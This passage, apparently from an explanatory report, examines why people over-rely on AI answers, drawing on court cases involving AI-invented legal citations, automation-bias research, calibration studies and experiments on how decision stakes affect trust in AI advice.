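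Authority bias may also have played a part. An invented citation looks like a real one, with a court, a volume and a page number, and the tool may come from a trusted legal publisher. Vaquill describes an April 2026 appeal in which a lawyer had used CoCounsel, made by the owner of the Westlaw database, and the court warned that such tools also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools.

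Confirmation bias is a plausible cause because a model can invent a case that supports an argument better than any real one. A lawyer who would read an unfavourable case closely might accept a favourable one without checking it carefully. But lawyers also look for favourable cases in ordinary databases, and the records don't show whether the same lawyer checked favourable and unfavourable cases differently.

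Court records can establish who signed a brief, when they learned of an error and what they did next, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone believed. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Lawyers who explain themselves usually do so under threat of punishment, which gives them a reason to say they innocently trusted the tool.

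### Ignorance, workload and misconduct

Some lawyers say they didn't know that language models invent sources. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes a ruling about one who said this was why he hadn't checked quotations. People representing themselves are especially likely not to know, and they may also have no subscription to a legal database. Free databases are incomplete, so failing to find a case in one doesn't prove that the case is fake.

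Ignorance can't explain every case. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who filed nonexistent quotations even though he headed the subcommittee on AI at his firm. More than 200 of the firm's staff had received training, and it had a policy on using AI. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

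Workload may be another reason. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. She argues that overworked lawyers with little support find AI tools especially attractive. But small firms dominate the American legal profession, and we can't tell whether their lawyers make this mistake more often without knowing their share of all filings.

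Liu and colleagues list the Lexos ruling among several in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. That explanation is compatible with automation bias, because a busy person has more reason to accept the machine's answer without checking it.

In other cases the lawyer's conduct looks worse than carelessness. Castel found that the lawyers in Mata had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance" of the truth. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) reports that a New York judge ended a case in February 2026 because a lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept answering requests to correct his filings with documents containing more fake citations. Too much trust in a machine doesn't fully explain why someone would keep filing fakes after a judge had pointed them out.

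### Why the count gives no error rate

The database contains only mistakes that someone noticed and a court wrote about. It omits a mistake if the other side never checks the citation or the parties settle before a court writes about it. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court documents are easier to obtain.

The number of AI-assisted filings is unknown too. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an attempt to estimate it in four state courts. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. After calibrating their methods on filings from Charlotin's database, the researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined.

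Without the total number of AI-assisted filings, we can't calculate how often they contain invented citations. The 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 filings but only 0.02% of 10 million. Most of the cases come from people representing themselves, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that they are more careless with AI than lawyers are.

The cases also don't show that high stakes make people rely on AI more. The database contains only failures and, unlike the trials that planted errors in doctors' advice, has no comparison group. Lawyers may check murder appeals far more carefully than routine letters and still sometimes fail. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT had invented police testimony in the appeal, which shows that lawyers don't always check even when a client's freedom is at stake.

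### Sanctions and verification rules

Courts have imposed heavier penalties since Mata, though not consistently. The table shows some of the best-known American cases.

| Case | Lawyers' response to the problem | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mata, 2023 | Defended the cases and submitted fake copies | $5,000 |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, 2025–26 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims based on them | About $110,000 in sanctions and costs |
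| Lexos, 2026 | Asked to correct the briefs within eight days | Fines of $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Fletcher v. Experian, 2026 | Gave the court less than a full account | $2,500 |
| Lnu v. Blanche, 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

In the Fletcher ruling, Elrod (2026), chief judge of a federal appeals court, wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This encourages lawyers to admit mistakes but does less to make them check their citations before filing.

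Typical fines are also small. Vaquill found dollar amounts in 158 of the entries involving American lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a brief takes three hours at $300 an hour, and that an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of leading to a $3,000 fine. Checking would cost $900 to avoid an expected fine of $150. Only the risk of losing a client, a reputation or a licence would then make checking financially worthwhile.

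One state supreme court amended its rules in 2026 to explicitly require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes proposals for similar duties in California and Texas. The appeals court that decided Fletcher had considered a special certification rule for AI but declined to adopt one because lawyers already have to check what they sign.

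There is little evidence on whether any of this works. One court said in 2025 that lighter sanctions had failed to deter lawyers, and cases kept increasing after *Mata* became famous, but the use of AI was growing too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Sanctions could therefore have made each lawyer more careful even as the number of cases rose.

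The fall in cases during 2026 is equally hard to interpret, because penalties, rules and models were all changing at once. The fall could also reflect a shift to errors that are harder to find. A database search will expose a nonexistent case, but Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that finding a misquotation or a misrepresented ruling requires the text of the decision.

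Automated checking can help, but it misses some errors and flags passages that have none. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave AI systems search tools to find them. A system using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged contained one. A lawyer who accepted a clean result from either system without reading the cases would again be relying on AI output without checking it.

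## What makes people trust AI answers, and how a decision's gravity changes that

Decades before ChatGPT, psychologists and engineers were studying why people accept a machine's output without checking it. Their early research concerned aircraft, ships and factories, where people relied on machines both too much and too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The review also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

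### Matching trust to reliability

Lee and See consider trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust should also differ between functions, because a system may do one thing well and another badly. Chatbots write fluent legal prose but sometimes invent cases, so a lawyer who judges the citations by the quality of the prose will trust them too much.

Lee and See also explain why trust and reliance can differ. A person's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, that trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and circumstances such as time pressure affect whether they act on that intention. People can therefore depend heavily on a system they have doubts about.

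*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students did a flight simulation. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. The aid still helped them overall, since they responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

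Overestimating the aid therefore can't explain most of these errors. The students had accurate instruments and either didn't check them or gave them too little weight. Some may have failed to check because people monitor a usually reliable machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, which Parasuraman and Manzey called complacency in a 2010 review. They concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone doesn't remove it. Skitka's students had to track a moving target throughout. A doctor with 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, or a lawyer with a brief due that evening, is in a similar position.

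### Having to justify a decision

If people skip checks because their attention is elsewhere, making them accountable for mistakes might lead them to check more. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, some students expected to have to justify their performance with an automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who were not, both in missing events that the aid failed to announce and in following its wrong recommendations.

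In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make both kinds of error. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel responsible.

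One possible reason for the difference is that pilots already answer for their mistakes at work, so an experimenter's request adds little. This may also apply to lawyers, since those who signed briefs with invented cases knew they were answerable to a judge, and another reminder might not have changed much.

Accountability can also lead people to make worse decisions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that this sometimes happens when people anticipate what a third party would prefer. For example, a doctor whose hospital has just bought an AI system may find it easier to defend a mistake made by following the system than one made by overruling it.

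### Seeing a machine make a mistake

Two findings seem to conflict in research on algorithms, meaning programs that forecast or recommend using fixed rules or statistics. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm's forecasts, including its errors, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster, an effect they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people moved their estimates further towards advice they believed came from an algorithm than towards the same advice from a person.

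Much of the conflict arises because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, while Logg's generally had no feedback on its accuracy. Trust also depends on the type of task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seemed to depend on measurable facts.

People often use chatbots under conditions closer to Logg's experiments. A wrong answer about a symptom or a legal rule usually looks like a right one, and people who never learn that it was wrong have no reason to develop an aversion to the chatbot. Even seeing mistakes may not cause an aversion, since most participants in the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues sided with an assistant they had just seen fail four times.

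Castelo's finding may also apply less to chatbots than to older algorithms. How much to give to charity is a subjective question, yet people in the donation experiment trusted the chatbot more than human advisers. A program that discusses someone's reasons in ordinary language may seem better suited to such questions than one that produces a score.

### What readers infer from an answer

Someone who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, answer questions on subjects such as science and history and explain their answers. For each answer, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible responses. The 301 participants saw only the question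 and the explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

The researchers grouped answers by how confident the reader (or the model) was and compared confidence with accuracy in each group:

calibration error = average of |confidence − share correct|, weighted by the size of each group

If a reader gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being correct and only 60 are, the calibration error for those answers is 30 percentage points. Readers' calibration errors were much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers overestimated the answers' accuracy.

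Some of this overconfidence came from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers who expected the models to be as accurate as they are in everyday use would have looked overconfident, even if they usually judge chatbots well.

A separate measure of whether readers could tell correct answers from wrong ones avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but readers' ratings scored only about 0.6. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

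Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The effect of length may be one reason people accept a chatbot's medical answer more readily than a doctor's hurried forum post.

The wording of the answer also strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "somewhat sure", and highest with "sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' confidence was closer to the answers' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

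But accurate wording did not improve the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They had to choose an answer, and most didn't know enough to find a better one than the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can check the answer, ask an expert or wait. A clear warning might also make people more willing to say "I don't know", which they rarely did with AI advice in the film experiments.

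The wording also has to reflect real differences in reliability. Steyvers and colleagues used probabilities that users don't normally see, and they note that the confidence a model states when asked tends to be less accurate. The confidence labels in the San Diego study are an example.

Making people less confident in general is not a solution either. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who judged claims using search results with people who used a model's explanations. The explanations lowered confidence in both wrong and correct judgements. With either kind of help, people who were wrong still had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

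### Measuring and spotting overreliance

Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies since 2018 that met their criteria for directly measuring whether people follow good AI advice and reject bad advice, and 20 of them used participants without relevant expertise. Attempts to improve how people rely on AI had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. In most of the studies, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which people rarely do when they ask a chatbot at home or at work.

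People's behaviour while using a chatbot may give earlier warning of overreliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and counted how many ended up in each person's work.

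People who avoided the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted, while those who didn't often skipped the instructions, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated over an answer and asked the chatbot about it, but still accepted the error. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did much the same when they asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real.

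A warning that appeared only when someone copied an answer would interrupt careful users less often than a permanent notice. But the experiment doesn't show that copying caused the errors. Anyone who pastes a whole answer will almost certainly paste the error in it, so copying is partly the same thing as the overreliance it is supposed to predict. Copying would also be a poor signal when the chatbot is right, because copying a correct answer does no harm.

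### Whether a better model improves joint decisions

If people can't distinguish good answers from bad, more accurate models would seem to be the obvious remedy. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show mathematically how a more capable AI could nevertheless make a person's decisions worse. In their model, a person and an AI each have evidence about a yes-or-no question, and some of it is the same. A doctor and an AI may both suspect pneumonia because of one shadow on an X-ray, for example. If the doctor treats the AI's view as an independent second opinion, she counts the shadow twice. Her decision then depends on a simple sum:

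combined evidence = her evidence + trust × AI's evidence

A trust of 1 means that she takes the AI's evidence at face value. If the AI is weak enough, it makes her less accurate than she would be alone whenever

overlap > 1 − trust / 2

where the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. With a trust of 1, the danger begins when more than half of it is old news. Within this range, a somewhat stronger AI can do more harm than a very weak one because it gives her more evidence to count twice. Once the AI becomes strong enough, the new information outweighs the double counting.

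The possible loss is small when trust is 1. For someone who would be right 76% of the time alone, with an overlap of 90%, the formula gives a lowest joint accuracy of about 75%, which occurs when the AI alone would be right about 65% of the time.

Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. With AI, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. GPT-4o raised it by about 8 points more than Llama did. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far too low for double counting to do harm.

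People could have gained still more from GPT-4o, which scored 88.4% alone and 85.1% when a person made the final decision. When a person and the model disagreed, the person chose the model's answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose it 92% of the time would have scored 87.7%. With Llama, a similar rule did slightly worse than people did, probably because people could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule didn't use. These participants, like the clinicians in Kenya, lost accuracy by ignoring good advice, although people in other experiments followed bad advice most of the time. Whether people rely on advice too much or too little depends on how often it is right and whether they can judge it.

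### Choosing an adviser for a grave decision

None of the trust studies described so far varied how much harm a wrong answer would do. Filiz and colleagues tested the effect of this in 2020 with 143 German students, who imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide a service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts lowered their expected payment by 40 cents.

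Each student saw one of six services. Of those who saw a service with grave consequences (driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files), 50.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% of those who saw one with milder consequences (matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather). The money at stake was the same for everyone, so the difference came from the harm the students imagined for other people or from something else about the services.

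The services differed in many ways besides gravity. People are used to computers forecasting the weather but not to computers assessing criminal cases, and may not have fully believed the stated success rates. The division by gravity was also rough, because students rated the seriousness of choosing recipes at 7.9 out of 10 and that of criminal case files at 8.7.

A follow-up, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), removed this problem by keeping the task the same. In it, 150 students chose between a management consultant and a computer program, again with success rates of 60% and 70%. Half read that a bad decision would barely affect the company's profits, and half read that it could destroy the company. In the low-stakes group, 17.3% chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% in the high-stakes group.

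This fits the earlier result, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about zero to 27 percentage points. The researchers emphasise a larger effect among the 99 business students, where 12% of those given the mild version chose the consultant, compared with 36% of those given the grave one. Among the other 51 students the pattern was reversed, with 7 of 23 (30%) choosing the consultant in the mild version and 6 of 28 (21%) in the grave one. These groups are too small to show that the effect differs by field of study, so the effect among all students is the safer guide.

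Other research is mixed. Filiz and colleagues cite a survey in which people were less willing to use algorithms to diagnose diseases than to check spelling. They also cite an experiment by Renier and colleagues in which the severity of an algorithm's error did not affect people's reactions. On balance, people seem somewhat less willing to let a machine make a grave decision, even when the machine is better at it.

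### Rejecting advice already on the screen

People who would not choose a machine to make a grave decision may still follow its answer once they have seen it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play the part of a drone operator. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its own answer, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

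The robot introduced itself as fallible. It agreed with participants at random, half of the time, whether or not they were right. Participants did not learn whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
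| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants' first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. Because it disagreed in only half of the rounds, the loss over the whole task was about half that shown in the table, or roughly 9 points in the laboratory and 12 online.

Uncertainty explains much of the deference. In both experiments, participants who changed their minds started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answers. The online participants also rated the robot better at the task than themselves. The robot's appearance mattered little, since a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and online participants changed their identification in 65% of disagreements even when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box.

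Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust AI in life-or-death decisions, but they didn't test a task in which mistakes were trivial, such as sorting pictures of cats and dogs. People might have deferred more, less or equally often in such a task. One result does suggest that gravity mattered. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians, when agreeing with the robot could have led them to kill innocent people, than after identifying enemies.

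### Choosing to consult and resisting advice

The results from Germany and the drone simulation are compatible because the participants faced different decisions. The students chose between two advisers before either had given advice, and they knew how often each succeeded. Those who chose the algorithm handed it the whole decision. The drone operators had only one adviser and no information about its success rate, and its unrequested opinion contradicted a memory they were already unsure of. Someone can prefer a human doctor to a computer and still struggle to dismiss a computer's diagnosis, just as investors who preferred human advisers often followed an AI's recommendation.

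People may also follow a machine's advice without crediting it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral decisions in the military, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Others agreed with the robot's advice but gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. They may have reached the same view independently, or the advice may have influenced them without their noticing, and their explanations can't show which.

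A decision's gravity could therefore make people less likely to consult an AI without making them less likely to follow its answer. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people consult an AI about a grave decision and 70 of 100 about a trivial one, and 60% of those who see a wrong answer follow it. The wrong answer would then mislead 30 people in the grave case and 42 in the trivial one. If it appeared automatically, so that everyone saw it, it would mislead 60 in each case.

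In two of the film experiments, people asked for advice less often when they were offered money for accuracy. That caution can't help when advice appears without a request, as AI summaries already do on shopping sites and red warnings do for Penda's clinicians. People are then protected only if they notice that the advice is wrong.

Neither the German experiments nor the drone simulation used a language model. The drone operators' robot gave no evidence for its opinion, whereas a chatbot can give a paragraph of reasons. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that the extra text would make people more confident in a wrong answer, although the people who worked with Llama seem to have used its reasoning to catch some mistakes. To test whether a decision's gravity makes people resist a chatbot's advice, researchers would have to show everyone the same wrong answer and vary only how much harm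 it could do.

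## Whether low-stakes experiments understate the harm

For now, the only way to learn how high stakes change a chatbot's effect on decisions is to piece together evidence from studies that also differ in many other ways. The table compares eleven of them.

| Decision | Participants | Kind of stakes | Consequences | Source of the AI's error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying household goods (Alessa and colleagues) | 70 people | Personal, low | Imaginary | Summaries picked for extreme changes | 84% would buy, against 52% |
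| Reasoning tasks (Enke and colleagues) | 1,236 students | Personal, $1.30 or $130 | Real | No AI involved | Higher pay clearly helped on one task only, from 38% to 48% correct |
| Reasoning puzzles (Shaw and Nave, third experiment) | 450 people | Personal, nothing or $0.20 and a lottery entry | Real | Planted | Wrong AI cut accuracy by 12 points, or by 19 with pay and feedback |
| Film details (Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2 to 4) | 2,508 people | Personal, nothing or up to $0.60 | Real | Questions picked so that the model would fail | 34 to 53 points more wrong answers, or 35 to 45 with money at stake |
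| Investing (Musso and Kappes) | Over 1,250 people | Personal | Real | Quality of advice not tested | People moved 43% of the way to the advice |
| A past conflict (Cheng, Lee and colleagues) | 800 people | Personal, a relationship | Real conflict, stated intentions | Chatbot instructed to be sycophantic | Belief in being right 1.03 higher on a 7-point scale than with a critical chatbot |
| What to do about symptoms (Bean and colleagues) | 1,298 people | Grave | Imaginary | Models' own errors and poor communication | No better than people without the models |
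| Judging medical answers (Shekar and colleagues) | 96 people | Grave | Imaginary | GPT-3's own errors | Inaccurate AI answers seemed about as trustworthy as doctors' answers |
| Diagnosing written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | 44 doctors | Grave | Simulated | Planted in half the cases | Score 14 points lower than with error-free advice |
| Treating patients in Kenya (Agweyu and colleagues) | 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients | Grave for some patients | Real | Model's own errors | Between 13 fewer treatment failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients |
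| Filing court documents (Charlotin's database) | Lawyers, people representing themselves and others | Personal and grave | Real | Models' own inventions | 2,334 known cases, no error rate |

### Why the effects can't be ranked

The numbers in the last column measure different things. The 32-point gap in San Diego is a difference in how many people said they would buy a product. The 14 points that the Pakistani doctors lost are marks under a scheme that also rewards careful reasoning. The comparison groups also differ. Marcoccia and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice. Qazi's team compared flawed advice with sound advice, so their result also includes the loss of useful help.

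Researchers often compare effects measured in different units by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' results vary. That would not help much here, because the resulting figure depends on how alike the participants are. A fall of 10 points is one standard deviation in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.4 in a more mixed group with a standard deviation of 25.

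Comparing studies of doctors with studies of shoppers would not isolate the effect of stakes, even if both reported results in the same unit, because the two groups also differ in their training, their reference books and the kind of error they saw. Few experiments with AI advice have varied the stakes within one task, and most of those that did used small sums of money.

### Influence, loss and total harm

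Alessa's remark in the UC San Diego announcement could be about how much language models influence decisions, how much harm each error does, or the total harm. Each of these needs different evidence.

The pay experiments give little support to the claim that advice has more influence when the stakes are high, since money made people reject wrong advice somewhat more often. The studies of serious decisions suggest that people are a little less willing to choose a machine for them, but don't show whether people resist its advice once they have read it. Influence could still be greater at high stakes for other reasons, such as time pressure or a difficult subject.

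A mistake does more harm when more is at stake, almost by definition. But a mistake about a serious subject does not always do serious harm. For example, clinicians at Penda's clinics adopted some potentially harmful advice, but follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed.

For a single decision, total harm combines influence and loss with how often the model distorts its answers:

expected harm = e × c × L

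Here e is how often the model distorts the answer, c is how much a distortion raises the chance of a wrong decision, and L is the loss from a wrong decision. The 1.3-point estimate for shopping used 4% for e and 32 points for c. If every extra purchase were a mistake that cost the buyer £20, the expected harm would be about 26p per summary.

### How much care would offset a larger loss

People may be more careful when a mistake costs more, which lowers c while L rises. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and feedback cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 80.0% to 57.7%. Taking these figures as c and keeping e fixed, the expected harm stays the same if the loss grows by a factor of:

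80.0 / 57.7 ≈ 1.4

If a mistake would have cost £20, the extra care people take when stakes rise makes up for an increase in that cost to about £28. Beyond that, expected harm rises even though people follow wrong advice less often.

The gap between a bad purchase and a bad mortgage is far larger than that. For a £5,000 mistake to do no more expected harm than a £20 one, c would have to fall by a factor of 250, from 80% to 0.32%. None of the experiments found a reduction close to this size. Unless models distort answers much less often when the stakes are high, a consequential decision will carry more expected harm than a trivial one.

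This calculation is greatly simplified. The loss of accuracy compared with having no AI is a better measure of c than the share of wrong advice that people follow. The table applies the same break-even calculation to this loss, using the increase in wrong answers for the film experiments.

| Experiment and measure of c | No incentive | With incentive | Break-even increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
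| Shaw and Nave, wrong advice followed | 80.0% | 57.7% | 1.4 times |
| Shaw and Nave, accuracy lost | 11.7 points | 18.7 points | None |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, extra wrong answers | 34 points | 35 points | None |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3, extra wrong answers | 47 points | 44 points | 1.07 times |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4, extra wrong answers | 53 points | 45 points | 1.2 times |

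"None" means the incentive did not reduce c, so any increase in the loss would raise the expected harm. Several of these differences could be due to chance, but the break-even point is below 1.4 on all the better measures.

The calculation also leaves out the size of the incentive. People who stand to lose their savings may be far more careful than people who stand to lose ten cents, and they may hire an expert or never ask a chatbot.

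Total harm to society also depends on the number of decisions. If people made 250 small purchases for every mortgage, and e and c were the same for both, £20 mistakes on purchases would do as much total harm as £5,000 mistakes on mortgages. A small bias in shopping summaries could therefore matter a great deal, even though few shoppers would notice the loss.

### Subtracting the benefit of good advice

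The formula counts only distorted answers, but the same adviser also helps people when it is right. Let b be how much sound advice raises the chance of a right decision, and G the value of avoiding a mistake in this way. Then:

net harm = e × c × L − (1 − e) × b × G

If L and G are equal, the adviser does more harm than good only when:

e > b / (b + c)

The size of the loss cancels out because doubling the stakes doubles both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. An adviser that helps people on average with small decisions will therefore help them more with large ones, if e, b and c stay the same.

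In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people without pay or feedback gained 26 points of accuracy from a correct AI and lost 12 from a wrong one. The AI would have lowered their accuracy on average only if it had been wrong more than 69% of the time. With pay and feedback, the gain was 17 points and the loss 19, which lowers the threshold to 47%. Both thresholds are rough, because each person answered only one puzzle without AI.

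High stakes can turn a helpful adviser into a harmful one when L is much larger than G. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone to stay at home with chest pain may cost a life, while one that correctly tells someone to stay at home saves an afternoon in a waiting room. Suppose, with invented figures, that advice is wrong 5% of the time, that wrong advice raises the chance of a mistake by 30 points, and that sound advice lowers it by 10. The harm outweighs the benefit once L is more than about six times G:

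(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 6.3

An experiment that pays the same amount for every correct answer can't reveal this problem, since every mistake in it costs the same.

### Checking, feedback and second chances

The experiments may understate the harm because important answers are often harder to check than the price of a bat and a ball. A patient can't verify a diagnosis by thinking harder about it, so the caution that comes with high stakes may not help much. But an answer that is easy to check can still go unchecked, as the invented court cases show.

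Feedback is also slower outside the laboratory. Before Shaw and Nave's participants got any feedback on a puzzle, they were about as confident in their answers when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Without feedback, they would have had little sense of which answers to doubt. Their average confidence was 82% on puzzles with the AI available and 78% on the one puzzle without it.

Many high-stakes decisions are also hard to reverse. A shopper can usually return a headlamp for a few pounds in postage, but a patient can't undo an operation. Waiting for more information is often worthwhile when a choice is irreversible. This makes the film experiments worrying, because access to AI almost stopped people from saying "I don't know". However, irreversibility mainly raises the loss from each error, and people may take more advice before making a choice they know they can't undo.

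### Bias that remains after the AI has gone

Most of the experiments measured a single encounter with an AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether a biased system affects people's decisions after they stop using it. Participants judged whether images of invented tissue samples, made up of dark and light cells, showed a fictitious disease. The disease was present if most of the cells were a particular colour. For some participants, a simulated AI labelled the samples. It was right about most of them but always wrong about one type with a 40/60 split of colours.

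The task was easy, and people without AI rarely made mistakes. The table shows the share of errors on the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, nearly half of the extra errors remained after the AI was removed, and in Experiment 3 almost all of them did. People also applied the AI's bias to new samples in which the colours were evenly split. In Experiment 2, those who had used the AI classified on average 2.9 out of five such samples in line with its bias, compared with 2.2 for those who had not.

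Practicing without the AI did not protect people from its errors. People who had done the task almost perfectly on their own made errors in 37% of cases when the AI started to mislead them. Although 81% of participants in Experiment 3 said they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations, noticing them gave little protection.

Vicente and Matute measured persistence within a single session, so the bias may have faded by the next day. They suggest that participants either needed time to start paying attention again or had learned a new rule from the AI. Learning a wrong rule would be more harmful, because it would not disappear once people started paying attention again. The participants were not doctors, who would have much more knowledge to check the AI's labels against. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later study, cites a case in which a group of clinicians unintentionally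 changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. It also found that warning people about possible errors reduced the bias they acquired.

### Feedback loops

People's biases can also enter an AI through its training data, and the AI can then pass them on to other people in a stronger form. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) demonstrated each step. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-classifying AI trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

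The AI amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When a model can't find a reliable pattern in the examples, it can improve its score by leaning towards the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the AI on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then gave that answer every time.

Another group first judged the faces without AI and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged hundreds more sets, each time giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. They now chose "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block. Because they answered first, they can't simply have copied the AI's response to that set. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such increase.

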